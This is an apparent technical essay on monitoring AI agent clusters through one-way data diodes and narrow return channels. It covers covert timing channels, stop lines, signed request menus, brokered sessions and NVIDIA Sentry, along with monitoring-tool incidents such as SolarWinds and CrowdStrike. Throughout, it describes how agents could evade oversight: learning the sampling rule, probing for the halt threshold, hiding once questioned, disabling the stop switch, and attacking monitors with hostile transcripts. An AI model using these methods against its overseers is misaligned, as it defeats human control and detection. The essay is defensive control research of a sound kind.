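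Chernoff's procedure takes the state that currently looks most likely and picks the experiment, or random mixture of experiments, that best separates it from its closest rival under the other hypothesis. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains that the choice of experiment improves as certainty about the truth grows. Chernoff proved that the procedure is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its loss approaches the lowest possible as the tolerated chance of error shrinks to zero. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) removed the restriction to finitely many states.

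The size of the gain depends on how much evidence each record provides. The standard measure of this is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, D, which is the average amount by which one record shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth. If a wrong verdict is as bad as having to read L records, the investigator needs roughly log(L) ÷ D records to reach a verdict.

Suppose a warning sign appears in 20% of the network records from a harmful session and 1% of those from a harmless one, while a reassuring sign appears in 20% of the file records from a harmless session and 1% of those from a harmful one. Each network record then supplies about 0.43 units of evidence if the session is harmful and 0.18 if it is harmless. For file records, these figures are reversed. A monitor that can request records soon favors one hypothesis and asks for the type that is more informative if that hypothesis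 is true, gaining about 0.43 units per record. If both hypotheses are treated as equally likely, a monitor limited to a fixed mixture does best with half of each type and gains about 0.30 units per record. With L at 1,000, the monitor that can make requests needs around 16 records, and the one with a fixed mixture needs around 23.

Nearly all sessions are harmless in practice, so the fixed mixture that needs the fewest records on average would consist entirely of file records, which identify harmless sessions quickly. Identifying a harmful session would then take about 2.4 times as many records as it would with adaptive questions.

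Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, analyzed when it helps to choose each observation based on earlier results. If one kind of observation is the most informative whatever the investigator currently believes, adapting gains little, and the operator of a one-way link should record that kind. They analyzed the freedom to choose when to stop separately, and found that its benefit always grows with the penalty for error. A monitor behind a diode keeps this freedom, because it can continue reading until it has enough evidence, as long as telemetry keeps arriving.

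All these results assume that the truth does not change while the investigator asks questions. What has already happened in a session cannot change, but the agent may behave differently once it notices the questions. The theory therefore gives roughly an upper limit on how much questions can help against a capable agent.

### Listening and probing on a campus network

*Understanding Passive and Active Service Discovery* (Bartlett, Heidemann and Papadopoulos, 2007) compared two ways of finding every server among 16,130 addresses on an ordinary network, at the University of Southern California in 2006. A server is a machine that answers requests from others. The passive method watched traffic at the university's connections to the outside world and listed any machine that accepted a connection. The active method tried to open a connection to every address on five standard ports. These scans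 ran from inside the campus every 12 hours, and each took one and a half to two hours.

| | First 12 hours, one scan | 18 days, 35 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Servers found by either method | 1,748 | 2,960 |
| Passive | 327 (19%) | 2,111 (71%) |
| Active | 1,707 (98%) | 2,773 (94%) |
| Passive only | 41 (2.3%) | 186 (6.3%) |

The percentages overstate the coverage of both methods, because the totals leave out servers that neither one found. A stricter test of the first scan counts only the 327 servers that passive monitoring had found. The scan found 286 of them, or 87%.

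The servers that passive monitoring missed were mostly idle. Passive monitoring found the servers that handled 99% of incoming connections in five minutes, while the scan needed more than an hour. This is fairly good news for one-way monitoring of agents, because harmful episodes usually involve some action. But one-way monitoring could miss an agent that has installed a backdoor and not yet used it, just as passive monitoring missed idle servers.

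Some of the gap also came from the passive monitor's location. It was at the edge of the campus and did not capture traffic that stayed inside. That probably explains much of its poor result for databases, of which it found 52% while the scans found 96%. A second passive monitor inside the campus might have found many of the missed databases without sending any probes.

The most useful finding for a diode's operator is that a passive monitor can learn from probes that someone else sends. During the 18 days, at least 65 outside addresses, some of them possibly malicious, also happened to be scanning the campus, and the passive monitor saw the servers reply. Without those scans, it would have found 36% fewer servers. In the AI cluster, a scanner controlled by the cluster's staff could probe every machine on a schedule, and the replies could cross the diode with the rest of the telemetry. The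 monitor would get most of the benefit of probing, though it could not direct the probes.

Bartlett and colleagues also tried recording only part of the traffic. Over the 18 days, passive monitoring found 5% fewer servers when it recorded only the first half of every hour, and 11% fewer when it recorded only the first ten minutes. A server missed during a gap can be found when it answers again later, but a harmful session that happens only once, during the 50 unrecorded minutes, is missed.

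### One harmful session in a thousand

The value of asking depends heavily on the alternative. In an invented case, the cluster runs 1,000 agent sessions a day, and one of them is harmful. The diode carries a short summary of every session but has capacity for only ten detailed records, and an analyst needs the detailed record to recognise the harm.

If the cluster picks ten sessions at random, the harmful one is among them 1% of the time. Suppose a preset local rule, which picks the ten sessions that contacted the most machines, catches it 50% of the time. Suppose also that with a return channel, analysts who read the summaries, compare them with recent cases and request ten records catch it 80% of the time. If one harmful session occurs every day, the average wait for the first detection is 100 days with random choice, 2 days with the local rule and 1.25 days with requests.

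So the return channel raises the success rate by 79 percentage points for an operator who would otherwise choose at random, but by only 30 points for an operator with a local rule. If the cluster's staff updated the rule every week on the analysts' advice, and this raised its success rate to 70%, the channel would add only ten points.

If the link can carry every detailed record, the analysts don't need to request any. They can choose their ten from the monitor's own storage and do at least as well, and software can read the other 990. Even if each record were a full gigabit, which is an enormous amount of text, the whole day's records would cross Story and den Besten's $70 diode in about 39 minutes, based on the 2.35 seconds that pydiode took to send a gigabit twice. For transcripts and ordinary logs, an operator who can send only ten records a day should probably buy a better link before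 considering a return channel.

The same reply fails for the internal values that a model computes as it works, which some monitoring methods need. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), that is two megabytes per token. At a million tokens per session, 1,000 sessions a day produce two petabytes. Sending all of it would take a link of about 185 gigabits a second, so it is hard to avoid choosing which values to send.

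Agents can also learn the local rule. Once they have fully worked it out, it catches nothing, so it does worse than random choice. Reserving a few of the ten places for randomly chosen sessions at least leaves the agents with a risk they can't plan around.

### Telemetry that nobody can challenge

A monitor behind a diode cannot send a *challenge*, which is a request whose correct answer nobody can prepare in advance. For example, a monitor with a two-way link might send a machine a fresh random number and require it to compute a digest of that number together with its system files. If an intruder has altered the files, or is replaying yesterday's telemetry, the digest will be wrong.

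A monitor that cannot send challenges to the cluster can have another device send them. Before the cluster goes into service, staff could install a sealed device that holds a secret list of random numbers and the times to use them, and give the monitor a copy of the list. The device issues each number locally as a challenge, the answer crosses the diode, and the monitor checks it. Digital signatures and timestamps also help, since they show which machine produced a record and stop anyone passing off an old record as new. But a compromised machine can put a valid signature on a false record, so the operator still needs independent measurements, such as the power meter and the copy of network traffic described in the last section.

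The cluster's staff can also stage a harmless imitation of an attack. If the telemetry shows nothing unusual, then something is suppressing the evidence or the settings are wrong. None of these checks lets an analyst direct a challenge at a particular machine when it looks suspicious. That requires a return path or a staff member who can walk over to the machine.

### Detection without intervention

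A slow response lowers coverage even when the analysts detect a problem quickly. Suppose an agent needs 30 minutes to copy a confidential dataset to an outside machine, and the analysts spot it after 20. If they need another 15 minutes to phone the cluster's staff and have them cut the connection, the agent will have finished copying by then. A stop line, which the next section describes, would stop the transfer in seconds.

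The operator can also slow the harm down. If the cluster holds every large outgoing transfer for an hour before release, the agent needs 90 minutes, and the same 35-minute response is fast enough. Local software can automatically cut any connection that exceeds a preset limit, and sessions can expire after a few hours unless the cluster's staff renew them. These measures delay legitimate work, which may be acceptable in a test cluster but not in a service with customers waiting. They also don't prevent harm that takes only seconds, though a stop line would often be too late for that as well.

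Intervention can produce evidence as well as prevent harm. An analyst might want to freeze a session to preserve its memory, or change an agent's task slightly to see whether the odd behaviour stops. If the monitoring system cannot send anything back, the analyst can still phone the staff and ask them to freeze the session. Experiments on a live agent are harder to arrange by phone, especially if each one depends on the result of the last.

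### Rerunning the model in the monitoring room

A defender of strict isolation could also reply that the laboratory owns the AI model, so it can put a copy in the monitoring room and question that instead. The model file can cross the diode in the permitted direction, and a one-terabyte file would take about five hours at pydiode's speed.

The copy largely solves the problem of internal values. The monitor can feed it the recorded transcripts of the few sessions that look suspicious and recompute the values, so the 185-gigabit link is unnecessary. The copy also lets the monitor partly check whether a transcript is truthful. If the recorded outputs would be very improbable for this model, given the recorded inputs, then somebody has altered the transcript or the cluster was running a different model. The comparison needs some tolerance, since different hardware can give slightly different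 results, and it won't catch a forger who uses the same model to write a plausible false transcript.

The copy cannot supply evidence from outside the transcript. For example, it cannot reveal what was in a file that the original agent opened unless the telemetry included the contents. An analyst can ask the copy why the original ran a certain command, but the answer is new text from a similar system and may have little to do with what caused the original behaviour. If the original tends to conceal things, the copy probably does too.

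Keeping a copy of the model in the monitoring room weakens security considerably. The diode stops an intruder in that room from reaching the model in the cluster, but not from reaching the copy. In a data centre meant mainly to protect the model from theft, as in RAND's design, this removes much of the benefit of isolation. The copy may also attack the monitor from within if the analysts give it tools or let other software act on its answers.

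A sensible compromise is to run the copy on a third set of machines with no internet connection, where analysts can question it but staff cannot take the file away. The analysts then have two-way access to a model without two-way access to the cluster. However, the new machines need protection as strong as the cluster's, and they roughly double the number of places from which someone could steal the model. For a laboratory that monitors its own agents and can afford this, the copy may well be better than a return channel. This is much less likely to work for an outside auditor, because a company that wants a diode between itself and the auditor is unlikely to hand over the model.

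### Finding the best one-way alternative

The best one-way alternative combines all the repairs that work without a return channel. Its budget should be about what the channel would cost, because almost any monitor improves with unlimited money.

The table splits the laboratory's invented figures by stage. Its last column shows a monitor that has a return channel as well as all the one-way repairs.

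| Share of episodes | Today | Best one-way alternative | With a return channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in enough detail | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Arrived | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Recognised | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| In time | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Coverage (the product) | 60% | 75% | 80% |

These figures would differ at other laboratories. A laboratory whose agents can do serious harm in ten minutes would gain more from the channel in the last stage, and one that needs internal values but refuses to copy its model would gain more in recognition. A laboratory that logs only text and has a wide link might gain almost nothing.

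The five-point gain in this example is also fragile. If the monitor's questions taught the agents to hide a little better, and the recognised share fell from 0.93 to 0.87, coverage with the return channel would drop to just under 75%. The laboratory would then have a larger attack surface and detect no more than it could with the diode.

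## Kinds of return channel and what each can carry

In the laboratory's invented figures, a return channel raised coverage from 75% to 80%. That channel could be a wire that carries one "received" signal per file or a cable over which analysts log in to the cluster, and their risks are very different. The table lists the kinds of channel from narrowest to widest.

| Return channel | Loss of coverage it repairs | What an adversary in the monitor could do | What an adversary in the monitored system could do |
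|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements only | Records lost in transit | Signal to the agents by delaying acknowledgements, or stall the telemetry by withholding them | Learn when the monitor is busy or down |
| Stop line | Harm that analysts detect but cannot halt in time | Halt the cluster, and signal through the choice of moment | Find out what provokes a halt |
| Fixed menu of signed requests | Details that nobody thought to record, and unanswered follow-up questions | Order anything on the menu at the worst moment | Infer the analysts' suspicions from their requests |
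| Brokered session | Questions and experiments that no menu foresaw | Run any command the broker allows | Watch the analysts work, and attack the broker through its replies |
| Full two-way connection | All of these, at machine speed | Anything the monitor's accounts permit, perhaps including copying the model | Attack the monitor's machines and see at once what works |

Roughly four of the five points of added coverage depend on analysts being able to make requests, which requires a menu or a wider channel. A stop line adds less than one point, because it raises only the share of detections that come in time, from 0.91 to 0.92. Acknowledgements add nothing, because the best one-way alternative already delivers practically every record.

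### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Acknowledgements can cause problems even though they are all identical and so look harmless. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory spent more than ten years studying these problems.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, describe a less secret system, "Low", that sends messages to a more secret one, "High". In the AI cluster, Low is the monitored system and High is the monitor. Without acknowledgements, Low has no confirmation that a message arrived and may delete its only copy before High has stored it. Acknowledgements solve that problem but create the covert channel mentioned earlier, in which malicious software in High varies the delay before each acknowledgement and an accomplice in Low decodes the delays.

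Sending every acknowledgement after the same fixed interval would close the channel. But as Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, pointed out, the interval would have to suit the slowest case, so the link would always run at its worst speed. The laboratory's alternative was the Pump, a trusted device that sits between the two systems and works like this:

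1. Low sends a message to the Pump and keeps a copy.
2. The Pump places the message in a buffer that holds up to *n* messages. If the buffer is full, the message waits for a space.
3. The Pump waits for a further, random time and then acknowledges the message. Low deletes its copy and sends the next one.
4. Meanwhile, the Pump passes the oldest message in the buffer to High, and deletes it once High acknowledges it.
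5. The Pump averages High's last *m* response times, and adjusts the random delay so that Low waits, on average, about as long as High takes.

The buffer separates High's acknowledgements from the ones Low receives. Low can observe High's timing directly only when the buffer is full, because it must then wait for High to free a space. A malicious High can fill the buffer by responding slowly, but this raises its average response time, and the Pump then slows Low down too. The signal becomes slower as well as noisier. When neither side is malicious, Low sends at about the rate High can receive, so the random delay barely slows the transfer.

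Kang and Moskowitz drew the delay from an exponential distribution, which makes longer delays rarer but sets no maximum. A delay drawn uniformly between zero and some maximum would be less safe, because High could hold back an acknowledgement until after the maximum, and Low would know for certain that the lateness was deliberate.

### How much a delay can say

Kang and colleagues gave a small example of the channel that the Pump is meant to suppress, in which High can make each acknowledgement arrive after either 1 or 2 milliseconds, with no noise.

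Let N(k) be the number of different sequences of acknowledgements that take exactly k milliseconds. The last acknowledgement in a sequence took either 1 millisecond or 2. Removing it leaves a sequence that takes k − 1 or k − 2 milliseconds, so

N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2).

Starting from N(1) = 1 and N(2) = 2, this gives 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers. If the count eventually grows by a constant factor x each millisecond, then x² = x + 1, and the positive solution is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Choosing one sequence out of N(k) conveys log₂ N(k) bits. Over a long message, the channel therefore carries

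log₂((1 + √5)/2) ≈ 0.69 bits per millisecond.

Four kilobytes, enough for roughly 700 words of detection rules, is 32,768 bits, so it would pass in about 47 seconds.

Using the two delays equally often would give slightly less, one bit per 1.5 milliseconds. The best code uses the short delay about 62% of the time because it is quicker to send. If High can choose any whole number of milliseconds, the limit rises to one bit per millisecond.

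Kang and Moskowitz put the worst case without random delays at 1/O bits per unit of time, where O is the shortest time in which Low can receive an acknowledgement. With random delays, they put it at 1/(nO), where n is the number of messages the buffer holds, provided that the average covers at least n responses. If O is 1 millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, the limit is 10 bits per second, and sending the four kilobytes takes about 55 minutes.

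They reached the lower figure by considering three attacks on the Pump. One left the buffer alone and signalled by moving the average up and down. They thought a full analysis of this attack would be too complicated, and relied partly on judgement to conclude that it stayed within the same limit.

### Measuring the Pump and replacing it

Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues at the University of Arizona built several of these devices and measured them on ordinary 1990s computers (*Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*). They started with a plain relay, which has a buffer but neither an average nor a random delay, and estimated that it leaked about 33 bits per second. At that rate, leaking the four kilobytes takes about 17 minutes. The channel was much slower than the textbook example, partly because TCP often acknowledges several packets at once, which disrupts the timing.

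With a covert channel running, the Pump carried 10–12% less legitimate data than the relay. Ogurtsov and colleagues accepted that reduction but were less satisfied with the argument that the Pump was secure. For every message, the Pump's High-facing half passes the current average, a many-bit number that High can influence, to its Low-facing half. The three attacks that Kang and Moskowitz had analysed might not be the only ones, so nobody could put an exact limit on the leak. In one test, Ogurtsov and colleagues deliberately averaged over a short run of 30 packets and used about 100 packets to send each covert bit, and the signal was still clearly visible in the delays.

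Their own design, the Quantized Pump, starts from the leak that the operator is willing to tolerate. Every T seconds, the half that faces High sends the other half a single bit, telling it to speed up or slow down by a fixed step. No attack can leak more than 1/T bits per second, as long as the two halves don't also influence each other through shared hardware such as a processor. With T at 10 seconds, leaking four kilobytes takes almost four days.

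This design needs a larger buffer, because Low may keep sending for some time after High has stopped accepting messages. If L is Low's top speed and R is the size of each step, the buffer needs at most ½(L/R + 1)LT. The laboratory's telemetry, at 100 megabits a second, would need about 690 megabytes with ten steps between zero and full speed. That was a lot of memory in the 1990s but isn't now. In the same group's NDSS presentation, *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, the basic version matched the plain relay's throughput, but a version designed for the smallest buffer reached only 45% of it.

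*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) modelled the Pump as a communication system with feedback, derived an upper limit on the covert channel's capacity, and gave a scheme for sending data through it. If the random delay has a maximum, the scheme's rate is above zero, so an adversary with enough time can send any amount of data. If the delay has no maximum, the rate is zero and only a finite number of bits get through. This supports the use of an exponential delay in the original Pump, since such a delay has no maximum. However, Kang and Moskowitz had conceded that a practical device must cap the delay so that Low does not wait forever. The scheme's rate is therefore above zero for a real Pump, although a high cap might make the leak very slow.

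Building the device was hard too. One of the 1996 prototypes adjusted the timing of TCP's acknowledgements. TCP acknowledges data before the receiving program has stored it, so this prototype could lose a message after reporting it as delivered. The other wrote every message to disk before acknowledging it, which was safer but slow. Kang and colleagues described the road from theory to a working device as "full of many potholes", and Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck (2005) still reported difficulties with manufacturing and certification in *The Pump*.

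A database that must never lose an update may need all these mechanisms, but an AI monitor rarely does, because forward error correction makes losses over a diode very rare. Acknowledgements are the best understood return channel but probably the least useful for monitoring. An operator who adds them anyway should end the channel at a separate logging device whose timing the agents cannot observe.

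### A line that can only stop

A stop line could be a single wire from the monitoring room to a switch in the cluster's power supply or its outgoing network cable. In the earlier example of an agent copying a dataset, it would save the 15 minutes the analysts lost by telephoning.

In the laboratory's figures, the line adds less than a point of coverage because the one-way repairs already include holding every large transfer for an hour. The line might let the laboratory shorten that hold, which could be worth more than the extra coverage. A laboratory that cannot delay its agents' work would gain far more from the line.

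An intruder in the monitoring room can at worst use the line to shut the cluster down, which is usually tolerable for a test cluster. Only the staff should be able to restart the cluster, because otherwise the intruder could switch it on and off at will.

The line can also carry information. A halt at a chosen second within an hour can convey nearly 12 bits (log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8) if an accomplice in the cluster later learns when the halt occurred. Requiring staff to restart the cluster by hand slows this channel drastically. David Goldschlag used the same idea in a device that Ogurtsov and colleagues describe. The device confirms each message to Low after a fixed time. If High's acknowledgement has not arrived by then, the device cuts all communication until somebody resets it. A malicious High can still send a signal by acknowledging late, but it then loses the link.

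Agents can also learn from an honest monitor. If an agent behaves a little more oddly each day until the cluster halts, it can find the analysts' threshold for halting it, as long as some record of its attempts survives the restart. It would help if staff copied the agents' working memory as evidence after each halt and then erased it.

The switch has to be out of the agents' reach, or they may disable it. The operator must also decide what happens if the wire breaks. If the switch needs a steady signal to keep the cluster running, a broken wire will halt the cluster. If it needs a signal to halt the cluster, a broken wire will leave the cluster running, and nobody will be able to stop it from the monitoring room. A test laboratory should probably prefer an unnecessary halt to a cluster it can't stop remotely.

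### A four-bit menu

Suppose the cluster accepts 16 kinds of request from the monitor. One retrieves the full record of a session, another turns on detailed logging for an hour, and another freezes a session to preserve its memory. Each request carries a cryptographic signature and a serial number, so an intruder can't record an old request and resend it. These requests restore much of the recording and recognition ability lost with a diode, because analysts can follow up on something odd within seconds.

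Choosing one of 16 items takes four bits. Most requests must also name a session, and picking one of 1,000 takes another ten. If the cluster accepts ten requests a day, the monitor can send about 140 bits daily through their contents. Sending four kilobytes this way would take about 234 days, compared with 47 seconds through the unprotected acknowledgements. The timing of the requests carries more information, unless the cluster releases them on a fixed schedule.

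The menu has much less capacity than acknowledgements, but it can do harm that they can't if one of its 16 items turns off detailed logging. An intruder in the monitoring room would need to send that item only once, just before the agents do something they want to hide. Acknowledgements can't turn off logging at any speed, because no honest software in the cluster treats them as orders.

Capacity can be misleading even when the only worry is a leak, because a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, imagined a noiseless channel whose first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second two ticks, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as n grows, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. Another of their zero-capacity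 channels delivers 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

They therefore proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. The operator specifies how many bits an adversary may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. The criterion suits an AI monitor because some of the monitor's most valuable secrets are short. With a Quantized Pump limited to one bit every ten seconds, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 43 minutes, while a one-bit signal that analysts have noticed the adversary might take ten seconds.

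The criterion still measures only what leaks. To judge orders, the operator has to work out the worst use of each item on the menu, alone and in combination with the others. A sensible rule is to include only requests that record more or restrict more, so that loosening a control always requires somebody on the cluster's side. Even these requests can do harm, since detailed logging of every session could fill the disks, and an intruder who freezes all 1,000 sessions has in effect used a stop line.

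Honest requests also reveal the monitor's suspicions to any agents that can see them. The monitor could send nine randomly chosen requests with each real one. An agent that saw a request for its own records would then know only that there was about a 10% chance it had attracted attention. Answering the extra requests takes some bandwidth and storage, but the diode described earlier has plenty of spare bandwidth for ordinary logs.

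### Two diodes and a cross-domain solution

An operator might try to make the menu safer by sending the requests through a second diode that points into the cluster. NCSC's January 2026 guidance calls this pairing of diodes an anti-pattern when software manages the exchange.

The same guidance recommends a single diode for bringing logs into an isolated monitoring network, because logs are hard to inspect. If an attacker uses a hostile log to take over the software that unpacks it, the isolated network gives them no way to send anything back. Adding a second diode gives them a path straight to the cluster. Even when both diodes work perfectly, together they carry traffic in both directions, much like an ordinary cable.

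NCSC describes a *cross-domain solution* for two-way traffic between mutually untrusted networks, which is a collection of controls built around one specific data flow. The controls have to cover every layer of the connection, with hardware enforcing them at the key boundaries. They include the hardware check on untrusted content described earlier, so a diode followed by a software filter does not qualify.

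Requests from a fixed menu are easy to check. Each request could be exactly 100 bytes long and contain an item number from 1 to 16, a session number from 1 to 1,000, a serial number and a signature. A simple circuit can discard any message with the wrong length or an out-of-range number. The free-text transcripts sent the other way are far harder to check, so the return direction is easier to protect.

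But the circuit does not check whether a request is wise. If a transcript takes over the monitor, it can make the monitor send well-formed requests with valid signatures, and the hardware will pass them. A cross-domain solution keeps an intruder from sending anything outside the menu of permitted requests, but it does not protect against dangerous requests on the menu.

### Brokered sessions and full connections

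A menu can't cover every question, especially in experiments on a live agent, where each step depends on the last result. NCSC recommends a *brokered connection* for outsiders, such as a supplier's support staff, who need access to industrial plant. The outsider connects to an intermediary machine in a separate part of the network, which relays the connection to the plant, so the plant's own machines are never directly exposed.

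For the AI cluster, the broker could record everything an analyst types, require a colleague's approval before a session starts, and block certain commands. The operator can also keep the broker switched off between incidents. NCSC warns that the broker's own security is critical, and asks operators to update it actively and use modern authentication.

Blocking commands is hard because a permitted program may be able to start others. Many text editors can, so permission to open a file in one may amount to permission to run anything. An intruder who controls the monitor can look for such gaps, and a broker that relays free-form commands can't check them as strictly as a circuit checks a 100-byte request. The agents could also attack, because whatever they write comes back through the broker to the analyst's screen, and hostile text may exploit a flaw in either. They can also watch which files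 the analyst opens. Recording the session helps investigators afterwards and may deter a human insider, but it won't stop a command that does its damage in a second.

A full two-way connection removes the broker. Ordinary log-collection software then works without modification, and the monitor can query thousands of machines automatically. But an intruder in the monitoring room can do anything the monitor's accounts permit. Agents that gain use of the connection can also try one attack after another on the monitor and see which succeeds, which a diode would prevent. A broker can relay automated queries too, so the direct connection probably adds little coverage to justify these risks. Its main advantages are lower cost and less work for the staff.

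### NVIDIA Sentry

Some newer products put the monitor in the agents' path so that it can act on what it detects. NVIDIA (2026) described one of them, Sentry, in October. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a network device with its own processor, separate from the processors that run the agents. In NVIDIA's design, the device sits on the only path between an agent and the AI model the agent relies on.

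According to NVIDIA, Sentry decrypts and inspects traffic in both directions and checks each request against the operator's rules on models, tools and data. It also reads the memory the agent is running in, so it does not depend on what the agent reports. AI models classify the agent's communications, either as they pass or separately, and the hardware can contain an agent within milliseconds. The device keeps records designed to reveal tampering. Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to have published a test of these claims.

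If they hold up, Sentry can prevent harm that takes only a few seconds, which analysts with a stop line would usually be too slow to catch. But its decisions take milliseconds, so a false alarm interrupts legitimate work before anyone can review it.

Sentry's separate hardware protects the monitor from the agents, but Sentry has no equivalent of a telemetry diode, which protects the cluster from the monitor. An intruder who took over Sentry's software could presumably block the agents' traffic, and perhaps read or rewrite it. NCSC warns generally that compromising a device that inspects decrypted traffic can undo the protection encryption provided. When Sentry refuses a request, the agent immediately learns something about the rules, even if it knows nothing about the device.

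An operator could combine the two approaches. Sentry would enforce a fixed set of rules inside the cluster, and a diode would carry its records to a separate monitoring room, where analysts look for subtler problems. The isolation between the rooms stays strict if the cluster's staff check and install new Sentry rules by hand. If the monitoring room can send rules over the network, the operator has added a return channel, and an intruder in that room could use it to switch off the rules that confine the agents.

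## Attacks and failures that came through monitoring tools

Attackers have used monitoring software to get into the networks it monitored, and in 2024 a faulty update to one security product crashed millions of computers with no attacker involved. These cases give a good idea of how much harm a monitoring connection can do, but it is much harder to estimate how likely a particular connection is to cause that harm.

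### SolarWinds Orion

Orion is network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. In 2020, agencies across the US government used it to monitor traffic on their major networks, and it stored passwords and other credentials for that work. Intruders got into the process SolarWinds used to build the software and added a backdoor (a hidden way in) to five releases. Customers then installed the backdoor as part of an ordinary update. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

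On 13 December 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive, *ED 21-01*, telling federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off immediately, because CISA knew of no other remedy. The directive also required agencies to treat all machines that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild them from trusted sources, and change every credential that Orion had used or stored. Three weeks later CISA replaced this blanket assumption and allowed agencies to investigate whether the backdoor had only signalled to its makers or the intruders had gone further.

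Discovery was slow. CISA described the intruders' access to the build process as "longstanding" but did not say how long it had lasted. According to SC Media, the directive followed press reports that hackers had taken information from the Treasury and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. According to CISA, the group coordinating the government's response was still trying to determine the incident's scope in January 2021.

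The backdoor entered the monitor through the supplier's updates, and from there the intruders could reach the machines being monitored. A telemetry diode would have blocked the route from the monitor to those machines. They would have had to send their measurements unprompted, so Orion would not have needed their passwords. But the diode would not have kept the backdoor out of the monitoring room, because the monitor's updates arrive by another path. It might not have kept the intruders out of the agencies either, since CISA had evidence that they also got in by ways that did not involve Orion.

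CISA eventually let agencies run a repaired version of Orion if they accepted the risk. They had to block Orion's communications outside the part of the network that manages devices, keep its logs on a separate system for at least 180 days, and install later updates within 48 hours. CISA also told them to weigh the remaining risk against the view of their networks that Orion gave them, which is essentially the trade-off the laboratory faces.

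### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on each protected computer and looks for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a routine configuration update that caused a widespread outage, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

The accident grew out of an attempt to improve detection. CrowdStrike had added a new type of rule to catch attacks that abuse the ways Windows programs communicate with each other. According to The Hacker News (2024), the most prominent of several causes was a mismatch in the rule's inputs, which CrowdStrike's validation failed to catch. The sensor's failure crashed Windows, which an ordinary program's failure usually doesn't do, so the sensor evidently had a great deal of privilege on the machines it protected.

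Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024). Crashing computers are hard to overlook, so people noticed the problem almost immediately, but recovery took longer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

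The harmful data here went straight from the supplier to the monitored machines. A diode that carried only telemetry out would have blocked the update, and the machines would have kept running that day. However, a sensor that never receives new rules gradually gets worse at recognising new attacks, so staff would have to bring updates in another way. The same faulty file would also crash a cluster if it were loaded from a USB stick. NCSC lists vulnerable software updates among the ways contamination enters an industrial network.

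Carrying updates in by hand helps because the delay lets staff test each one on a spare machine first, and this update would have crashed the spare. An operator doesn't need a diode for that, because any connection that holds updates until somebody has tested them would have prevented this accident just as well.

### Splunk, Cisco and flaws in the monitor itself

Splunk Enterprise collects logs from many machines so that analysts can search them in one place. In June 2026, Splunk disclosed in *Unauthenticated Arbitrary File Creation and Truncation in a PostgreSQL Sidecar Service Endpoint* (2026) that one component of some versions had no login check. Anyone who could reach it over the network could create files on the Splunk server or cut existing ones short. Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre, warned in *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Vulnerability Affecting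 Splunk Enterprise* (2026) that an attacker could take over the whole server and move on to other machines inside the organisation.

CISA (2026) added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 18 June, eight days after Splunk disclosed it. Splunk acknowledged "limited exploitation" the same day but did not say how many customers were affected. Cal-CSIC's sources knew of no attacks before the disclosure, but this is only mildly reassuring because Splunk's advisory gave no method of detecting attacks.

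A diode between the AI cluster and a Splunk server would have stopped an intruder on the office network from reaching the cluster through the server, though it would not have protected the server itself. It would probably also have kept the agents from exploiting the flaw, because they could have sent packets to the program that receives telemetry but could not have held a two-way exchange with the faulty component. The fix would have been easy to deliver because Splunk would be on the receiving side of the diode, where the monitoring room can download updates through its own connection.

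An attack can also arrive inside the material a product inspects. Cisco's Secure Email Gateway checks messages for malicious attachments. According to Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026), attackers in October 2026 were exploiting a flaw in how the gateway handled attachments, and a specially made attachment could give its sender full control of the device. Cisco had found the flaw in its own security scanning and learned of the attacks that month. It is unclear when the attacks began or how many succeeded. Cisco warned that intruders might erase their traces and advised customers to check logs kept outside the device.

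A diode would deliver an attachment like that just as readily as it would a hostile transcript. Wazuh, another monitoring product, had a comparable weakness. In certain configurations, a compromised machine it monitored could take over the monitoring server, according to *Wazuh Server Deserialization of Untrusted Data Vulnerability* (2025), from the Western Australian government's WA SOC. In both cases, a diode can contain the damage but can't protect the monitor.

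Both installing updates and delaying them can create risk. Orion's backdoor reached customers who installed new releases, while the Splunk flaw was most dangerous to those who were slow to install the repair (customers still on version 9.4 or earlier never had the flaw). CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the Cisco flaw. A cluster behind a diode can usually test updates for longer, since fewer attackers can reach an unrepaired machine there. The monitoring room has more connections, so it has less time to test updates before installing them.

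### Observing and commanding

All these products do some monitoring, but their control over the monitored machines differed greatly. A Splunk server that only receives logs holds many sensitive records but has little control over the computers that sent them. Orion held credentials, while Falcon ran its own code on every computer it monitored and accepted new instructions from its supplier.

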